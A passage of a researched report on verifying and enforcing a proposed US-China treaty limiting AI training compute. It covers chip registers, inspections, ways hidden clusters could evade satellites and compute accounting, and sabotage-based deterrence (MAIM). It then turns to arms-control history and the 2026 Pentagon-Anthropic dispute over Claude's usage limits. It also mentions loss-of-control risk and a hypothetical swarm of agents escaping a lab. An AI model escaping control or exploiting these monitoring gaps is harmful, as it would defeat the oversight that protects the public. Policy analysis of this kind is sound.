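| Threshold | A level of capability or computing power, with no figure | A ban above 10²⁴ operations, monitoring above 10²² |
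| Inspectors | A new international authority | A technical body, American and Chinese inspectors, and national intelligence agencies |
| Penalty | None named | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, and finally sabotage or military force |
| Way out | None named | 12 months' notice, while giving up all large groups of chips |

The thresholds are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations chips perform during training. A company could do a training run below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it would have to hand over its code and data for review beforehand, and an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, would each have to approve the run in writing. Anything above 10²⁴ would be illegal. The limit for further training of models that predate the treaty would be 10²³.

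These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed ban's threshold. Companies could keep running those models but could not build their successors. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they chose a compute threshold with a wide safety margin.

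### Who could order an inspection, and who could punish

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. A technical body beneath it would keep the registers and coordinate the inspectors. If a party suspected a secret site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

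But under the current draft, the council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where the idea came from, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. A refusal would at least be informative. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a treaty can define a failure to cooperate as a violation in its own right. The draft also assumes that both countries will keep spying on each other, and forbids them to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring.

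Penalties have the same weakness. The council can demand extra monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions, but it decides by consensus, and the text does not require an accused member to abstain. The remaining option against the United States or China is Article XII, "Protective Actions". Any party with credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence may, as a last resort, sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The other parties promise not to treat this as aggression. So if either the United States or China cheated, the other would have to enforce the treaty alone.

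The draft would allow the same measures against countries that never signed. Scher and colleagues think the treaty needs to cover them because they estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps two years. The legal case for this is weak, because it relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

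The treaty would require a departing state to remove or destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment during the notice period, and the state would remain a possible target afterwards. But a state that wanted to leave so it could race ahead in AI development would have strong reason to keep its chips. The authors suggest stronger options that they left out of the treaty text, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's data centres.

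Unlike California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act, the draft makes no general exception for armies. Military data centres would get less intrusive inspections, but inspectors would still have to confirm that nobody was training a banned model there. The draft limits what a state may build, but it would not stop a defence ministry from using an existing model for surveillance or weapons, so even a treaty this strict would not settle a dispute over permitted uses.

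### Finding the chips

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories, so nearly every proposal starts by counting the chips. Under the draft, each country would register every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' type, number, location and, where possible, serial numbers. Countries would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

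Inspectors would then look for chips that a country had left out. Sales records show who bought them. Power records and satellite images reveal large sites, because AI chips use a lot of electricity and turn it into heat. Scher and colleagues would also send inspectors to aluminium smelters, in case somebody had converted one into a data centre. The table gives their estimates for foreign inspectors and, in the last column, their schedule for bringing each size of cluster under monitoring.

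| Chips (in H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Most useful ways to find them | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Satellites, power records, sales records | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Satellites, power records, sales records | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Sales records, whistleblowers; satellites help a little | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Sales records, whistleblowers, watching the black market | Day 100 |
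| 16 | 2 years | Sales records, whistleblowers, watching the black market | Year 2 |

The schedule doesn't quite match the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit. Two years seems more realistic. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts before cooling, no more than some home car chargers, which is too little for any satellite to detect.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that if dangerous models came to need fewer chips, the first part of a treaty's enforcement to fail would be finding hidden chips, because satellites may miss sites that use less than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Inspectors should still be able to control the chips they already monitor, since they can cut the power to a monitored building as a last resort. They should also still be able to track new chips, which pass through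 a handful of companies. The Dutch firm ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors.

Public information would already help a lot in checking a treaty, but it isn't enough. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings, though it looked only at large sites. Governments could trace more chips with customs data and spies. Even so, hiding 1% of the total would leave about 200,000 chips outside the treaty, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

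### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish permitted work, such as running a chatbot, from forbidden training. The operator would declare every job. Inspectors would rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust and check that the results matched. In a method called compute accounting, they would add up the chip time used by the declared jobs to see whether enough was left over for a banned run.

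To rule out a single banned training run, inspectors would have to account for nearly all of a large data centre's computing time. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one H100 chip about 280,000 hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of them. With 100,000 chips, the share would be more than 99.6%.

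A cruder check, limiting the connections between chips, might work better. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out very little. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest wiring chips into groups of, say, 128, with only a slow connection to the outside. The groups could still run a chatbot but couldn't easily join up for a large training run. New methods for training over slow connections would weaken this check, which is one reason the draft treaty restricts research on such methods.

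Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, set out six ways to verify how a country uses its chips. Three rely on technology and three on people. The table also includes the inspections and records that other proposals emphasise.

| Method | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips have left the building | Usable now, if states grant access |
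| Purchase and power records | Where to look for undeclared chips | Usable now for large sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies | Secret sites and false declarations | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Security features inside chips | Which programs a chip ran | Some exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared job | Research |
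| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared jobs explain all the activity | Research |

Devices that report on a chip are the hardest to get right because each side will suspect the other of tampering with them. An American inspector has little reason to trust a monitoring chip made in China, and vice versa. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding this problem by recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The recording gives inspectors raw evidence, but someone still has to interpret it.

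Secrecy makes an AI treaty harder to check and enforce. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes ideal verification as proving that a party is following the rules without exposing either side's most important secrets. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make this possible. The tools would need to be very good, because an inspector who can examine a company's training code can also steal it.

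Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most verification methods still needed years of research, but that physical access could often make up for missing technology. One promising device, a tamper-resistant processor attached to existing chips, might take less than two years to design and test. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such hardware, and still thought the best estimate for a version that could resist a state was two to five years. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend on in-person inspections of data centres. The IAEA similarly uses inspectors, seals and about 1,400 cameras. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares each of the agency's tools with AI's needs, without assuming that they all carry over.

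Whistleblowers can expose violations without new verification technology. The draft would forbid retaliation against them, cancel any non-disclosure agreement that prevented them from reporting, and require countries to offer them and their families asylum. A secret project big enough to matter needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues caution that this depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. A government can make disclosure less likely by choosing loyal people and holding their relatives.

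### A fixed limit and cheaper training

Even if every chip were registered and every inspector did the job perfectly, the limit would weaken each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third every year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁴-FLOP model with 10²⁴/3ⁿ FLOP after *n* years.

After two years that comes to about 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in 81 days instead of two years. After a little more than four years it falls below 10²², the draft's lowest threshold for monitoring, and the same 16 chips would need about a week. If the treaty lowered its limits to keep pace, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring home computers would be possible and think it would be wrong to try. Progress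 can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed to roughly a seventh.

The draft treaty would therefore ban the research as well, which is its most intrusive part. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff between them, which makes this somewhat easier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban, but ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits. A few people working on a new idea with ordinary computers would still be very hard to find.

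Events since the draft have also made its research ban harder to check. The draft lets companies keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to do much AI research. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that models were helping to build their successors. A research ban would now have to cover models as well as researchers, and Scher and colleagues expect it to be much harder to check what an existing model is working on than whether somebody is training a new one.

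### When cheating pays

No inspection scheme catches everything, but a treaty can work without perfect detection if cheating is a bad enough bet. Let *G* be what a state gains from a breach that nobody detects. If others detect the breach, the state loses that gain and pays a penalty, *S*. If the chance of detection is *p*, the state can expect (1 − *p*)*G* − *pS* from cheating. This is negative, and cheating is a losing bet, when

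*p* > *G* / (*G* + *S*).

With *G* at 100 and *S* at 50, inspectors need more than a 67% chance of catching the breach. If *S* rises to 400, the threshold falls to 20%, so harsh penalties can make up for mediocre inspections. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows how to put a value on being first to superintelligence.

The formula also assumes that others can still punish the cheat after they find out. But a state that had built superintelligence might be too strong for anyone to punish, in which case *S* would be zero and the required chance of detection would rise to 100%. Even certain detection would fail in practice, because nobody could take the gain away. Most arms treaties face less of this difficulty, since one hidden missile doesn't make a country invulnerable.

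Treaty advocates answer that inspectors must detect a breach early, while the violator is still weak. In the formula, *p* then means the chance of detecting the breach before it pays off, which depends on how long the breach takes. If inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering a secret project in any given month, they have a 72% chance of finding it within a year but only 27% within three months. With *S* at 50, a three-month project is worth attempting, but a year-long one is not.

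Much of the draft is meant to slow cheating. Because existing chips are gathered in declared buildings, anyone who cheats has to collect new ones in secret, and production limits reduce the supply. The low training limit also helps. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed it in just over a day, too fast for anyone to intervene, but the authors don't expect a model of that size to be dangerous. The same cluster would need more than three years for a run a thousand times larger. More efficient training would shorten that time, so the case for early detection depends heavily on the research ban.

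Destroying all AI chips would delay violators even longer, since they might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. Scher and colleagues decided against it because the world would no longer be able to use existing AI.

Their other answer is that superintelligence may not be worth building. Suppose a state that builds it has a chance *r* of losing control of it and suffering a loss *L*. An undetected breach is then worth (1 − *r*)*G* − *rL*, which is negative when *r* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *L* is 1,000 and *G* is still 100, cheating is irrational at any risk above about 9%, even without inspectors. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%.

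This argument is strong for leaders who accept the 10%, but a treaty also has to restrain those who don't. A leader who puts the risk at 1% still values the breach at 89, so only detection and punishment will deter them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to sign. Shared fear may make a treaty possible, but a government whose fear fades after signing would be tempted to cheat.

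### Enforcement by threat of sabotage

Some strategists think states will stop each other whether or not they have a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology founder Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state's rival is close to superintelligence, the rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone may die if it doesn't. The state therefore has reason to wreck the rival's project first, and a rival that expects this may not start.

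MAIM deals with the risk that a cheat becomes too strong to punish, because rivals attack before that happens. It also requires neither inspectors' consent nor a vote. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe an escalation that begins with cyberattacks and tampering with models and ends with the destruction of data centres or chip factories. They add that MAIM is stable only if each side can see and disrupt what the other is doing.

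Both conditions could fail. A government that expects sabotage will isolate its computers, vet its staff and perhaps build underground. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing but warns that if projects could withstand hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, a situation it considers dangerously unstable. A leader might then have to choose between bombing a nuclear-armed rival on uncertain evidence and letting its project continue. If the rival expects the leader to hesitate, the penalty in the formula shrinks again. A false alarm could also start a war over a data centre that had broken no rules.

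A treaty would reduce some of these dangers. Registers and inspections would give each side better evidence than spying alone, and chips in known locations are easier to disable with limited force. The draft also requires an attacking state to say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. But Barnett and Scher's precedents for sabotage are Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's. None involved one superpower attacking another in peacetime, which the United States or China would have to do to enforce this treaty against the other.

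## Have treaties bound powerful states, and what have governments agreed on AI?

No higher authority can force the United States and China to keep a promise, so a treaty between them lasts only while each thinks it worth keeping. Some sceptics conclude that international law has no force at all, and the technology analyst Ben Thompson uses it as his example of rules without an enforcer. The history of arms control offers the sceptics considerable support, but powerful states have also kept some agreements that required real sacrifices.

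### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. Its inspectors would look for secret projects. Any state that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States, which had the world's only atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

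The Soviet Union instead wanted states to ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before settling the controls. It also refused to give up its veto. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition blocked the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

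Both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted control of atomic weapons, but each proposal asked one of them to take most of the risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its research while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before it knew whether the Soviet Union would admit inspectors. Neither government tried very hard to reassure the other. Stalin had begun a crash programme the year before, and the Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty if one country were clearly ahead, because a freeze would favour the leader and requiring the leader to disarm first would favour everyone else.

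### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 avoided that problem by requiring much less of the strongest states. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, could keep them and promised only to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

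In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty accounts for only part of the difference, since bombs are expensive and American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build them. But inspections probably made it easier for a country to forgo nuclear weapons, because it could see that its neighbours were forgoing them too.

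North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its samples did not match the amount of plutonium it had declared, and the next year it announced that it would leave. It suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect, and froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

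Inspectors caught the discrepancy 14 years before the nuclear test, but the enforcement that should have followed failed. The treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, and North Korea argued that it had to give only the one day of notice remaining from 1993. It could keep the nuclear plant it had built as a member. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test, and a military attack would have risked North Korean artillery fire on Seoul. If one of the world's poorest countries could leave this treaty and test a nuclear weapon, the United States or China could leave an AI treaty even more easily.

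### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans a whole category of weapons for every member. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official sponsors, yet it expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it ratified. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, did much of the work. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris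 Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

The Soviet Union could expect to gain from cheating on the treaty, because both the chance of detection and the likely penalty were small. The Americans complied, but President Nixon had already ended their offensive programme in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones.

Negotiators later drafted a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The conflict between inspection and secrecy is sharp in biology because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may use much the same equipment, so inspectors have to look closely to tell them apart. AI inspectors would face the same conflict.

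### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual counterexample. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. According to *Lessons for COP30*, an otherwise pessimistic article about environmental treaties, the protocol phased out 98% of these substances worldwide.

Self-interest explains a lot of this. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that even if the United States acted alone, it would gain far more from avoided skin cancer than it would spend on replacing CFCs. A few large companies made most of the chemicals, and the biggest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. The treaty also gave less willing countries reasons to join. Members could not trade the restricted chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose access to supplies and markets. A fund financed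 by rich countries paid poorer ones to switch.

Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal producers and emissions fell again, without foreign inspectors needing to enter Chinese factories.

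AI shares some of these advantages. A few companies control the supply of advanced chips, so a treaty's members could refuse to sell chips to countries outside it. But training a model releases nothing that a monitoring station on another continent can measure. A substitute would also be much harder to find for superintelligence than for CFCs, because countries want superintelligence for the same power that makes it dangerous.

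### What 224 studies found

Four cases are too few to show how often treaties work. The broadest attempt to find out is by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a review in PNAS. The team searched about 24,000 records for studies that had measured what a treaty achieved, and found 224. About 82 of these reported enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically, in an analysis covering 53 treaties.

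Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The researchers found no measurable benefit, on average, from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, two of the researchers, Poirier and Hoffman, suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them.

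Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is a difficulty for AI proposals, which focus mostly on inspections and reporting. North Korea's case fits the finding, since good information did not lead to a timely response.

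This result is an average, so it can hide a success like the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty. Poirier and Hoffman also accept that researchers have studied many treaties too little to detect an effect. Security treaties are especially hard to evaluate, because nobody knows how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without a treaty. Inspections may also be necessary for enforcement even if they achieve little by themselves, since nobody can punish an undetected breach.

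Treaties also seemed to work better when fewer parties negotiated them. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier puts the favourable number at fewer than about five countries. Researchers found larger effects around the time of signing than after a treaty came into force. Poirier thinks the negotiations themselves may cause much of the effect, because officials meet and the press pays attention. Another possible explanation is that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

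### Reciprocity and shallow promises

In *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later*, the lawyers Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner say they never denied that international law matters, although many colleagues read their earlier book that way. They argue that states cooperate because each gains from it, and that a treaty helps by settling what counts as cooperating. Cooperation can be stable for a long time without a world police force, because a state that cheats loses the future benefits. It breaks down when the balance of power or the states' aims change. Goldsmith and Posner also expect deals between two states to be sturdier than deals among many, and they doubt that law can do much to restrain a powerful state against its interests.

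The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 followed this pattern closely. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors watch. Each side had something to gain, because the other's missiles could reach their targets within minutes. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many as it liked. The PNAS review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it could not have counted this one and would not cover an AI agreement between just the United States and China.

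A high rate of compliance may not show that a treaty has changed what states do. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in the 1990s that states mostly sign "shallow" commitments, which require little that they would not have done anyway. Suppose a treaty limits each country's pollution to 100 units. A country that already emits 90 will comply without changing anything. If the limit were 50 and the treaty led the country to cut its emissions from 90 to 60, it would be in breach despite polluting a third less. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* distinguishes keeping a rule from changing behaviour because of it.

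The shallow-commitment argument explains the American record on biological weapons and what the five nuclear powers accepted in 1968, but not the destruction of 2,692 missiles. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) also points out that a treaty can both attract states already inclined to comply and make it harder for them to change their minds later. That seems right, and it is probably the most a treaty can do to a great power. If Washington and Beijing both came to fear losing control of AI, a treaty could help them keep acting on that fear when a rival company or a new leader was tempted to race.

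### One convention and two UN bodies

There is already a binding treaty on AI, at least on paper. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires its parties to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By late October 2026, twenty countries and the European Union had signed it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories include the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China or Russia.

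The convention was still not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe, and only the European Union had ratified it, in May 2026. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) attributes the delay to the parliamentary votes and legal reviews that ratification requires, and to the fact that governments already get some credit for signing, which is quick. Ratification would start regular meetings where members could not punish anyone but would develop shared expectations about what the convention requires.

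Even in force, the convention would not cover the uses of AI that matter most in a dispute with a defence ministry. It excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect other international law. Each member chooses how far to apply its obligations to private companies. Norway and the European Union have promised to apply them in full, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for security and for most private activity to limit what the convention can achieve. The convention also sets no limit on computing power or on a model's abilities, so it would not slow development.

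The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025, both limited to civilian AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who summarise the evidence on risks and benefits each year without recommending policies. The other is a yearly dialogue among governments, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can inspect a developer or order a government to do anything.

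The panel might still be useful, as climate scientists' joint reports have been, because states can hardly agree on limits while they disagree about the danger. But in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. Only Paraguay joined it, and 117 countries, including China, voted in favour. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

### What Washington and Beijing have written down

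Talks on AI between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have recently moved faster. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. Xi Jinping then visited Washington. On the day they met, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

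By the end of the visit, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. The White House promised the next exchange "by November" and China "in November". The Americans also wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI", because Trump dislikes the term "AI". A reader who took "super intelligence" in its usual sense could easily think the two countries had agreed on much more than they had.

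Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Most of what officials have claimed since then rests on their own remarks.

| Subject | Where it comes from | How definite it is |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Written statements by both governments, September | Agreed, with no promise beyond exchanging views |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments, September | Agreed, but the published sentence doesn't define an incident |
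| Sharing ways to test models before release | Speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, November | An American expectation |
| More cooperation on AI | China's written account of the Shenzhen meeting | A general pledge |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Television interview with Bessent, 20 November | China's account is much vaguer |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters, 20 November | No details |

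Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which would be the most important of the claims if it held up. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of this commitment from the same interview. One covers "any military decisions", and the other covers only the launch of a "major military operation". Under the narrower version, a commander could approve an operation and leave AI to pick the targets.

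China's official news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That is compatible with Bessent's claim but doesn't confirm it. In a firmer precedent from November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account.

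The guardrails are a reversal for Trump, who had ruled them out two months earlier. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no indication of what they would restrict or when negotiations would start. His remarks also did not make clear whether the exchange promised for November took place separately from the summit. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could fill in the details.

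The incident channel is the most practical part. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, a quick call could stop Beijing from mistaking it for an attack by the US government. Bessent described the channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report of his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such a channel works without verification because both countries want to avoid an accidental war. But, as in the voluntary arrangements between developers and their testers, each side would learn only what the other chose to report, and either could stop answering.

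### Why neither government wants to slow down

The Trump administration objects to slowing down mainly because of China. Trump insists that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China to lead, and Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Bessent described the military agreement in the same interview and saw no conflict between the two. The administration also objects to international bodies as such. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt at centralised control of AI.

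China presents itself as a supporter of global rules, and Xi has asked for safeguards more openly than Trump has. But China says it objects to limits that would keep it behind. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 claims an equal right for every country to develop AI and opposes using technological monopolies and trade barriers to stop others from doing so. Beijing would see a cap on computing power as much like the American controls on chip exports, unless the cap held back American companies at least as much as Chinese ones. The initiative also calls for AI to remain under human control, but that demand concerns how countries build AI and has little to do with how fast they build it.

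The two positions fit the prisoner's dilemma well, since each government cites the other's progress or restrictions as its reason not to stop. Neither has said publicly what the other would have to do for it to change its position. Beijing also gained new grounds for suspicion in the week of the Shenzhen summit. On 16 November the United States announced tighter rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, and the rules took effect on the day the presidents met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

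These controls could make a later treaty harder to check. Inspectors could count the world's AI chips fairly easily as long as nearly all of them come from a few companies that cooperate with Washington. Bessent says China is already ordering few of the chips it is still allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own supply chain. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If he is right, there is still time to agree on a register of chips before a large share comes from factories that only Beijing can inspect.

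## What happened when a government pressed a developer to drop its limits?

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove two limits on how the US military could use its model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government declared the company a risk to national security. No treaty covered the dispute, so it went to American courts, where two courts reached opposite results. By late November the Pentagon had stopped using Claude for military work, according to its technology chief, and Anthropic had kept both limits.

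### Two promises that Anthropic could not check

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and later got their own version, Claude Gov. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

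Anthropic's terms were looser for the military than for civilians. They allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking. They had always banned two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and kills its targets without a human decision.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not change or switch off a model after the Pentagon installed it. Software inside Claude Gov scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores. If an analyst had used Claude to compile files on thousands of Americans, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it.

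### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also thought surveillance law had fallen behind. American agencies can legally buy some personal data, such as phone location records, from commercial brokers. A few analysts could never read all of it, but an AI model could combine it into a profile of almost anyone. A promise to obey the law would still permit much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

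The Pentagon's main worry was that a supplier might interfere with a military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its bans only if officials called the company for approval in real time. A commander under attack can't wait for that approval. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon.

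On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. The order appeared in his memorandum under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

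Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its contracts, or to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin later noted that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and went much further, writing that no company that did business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

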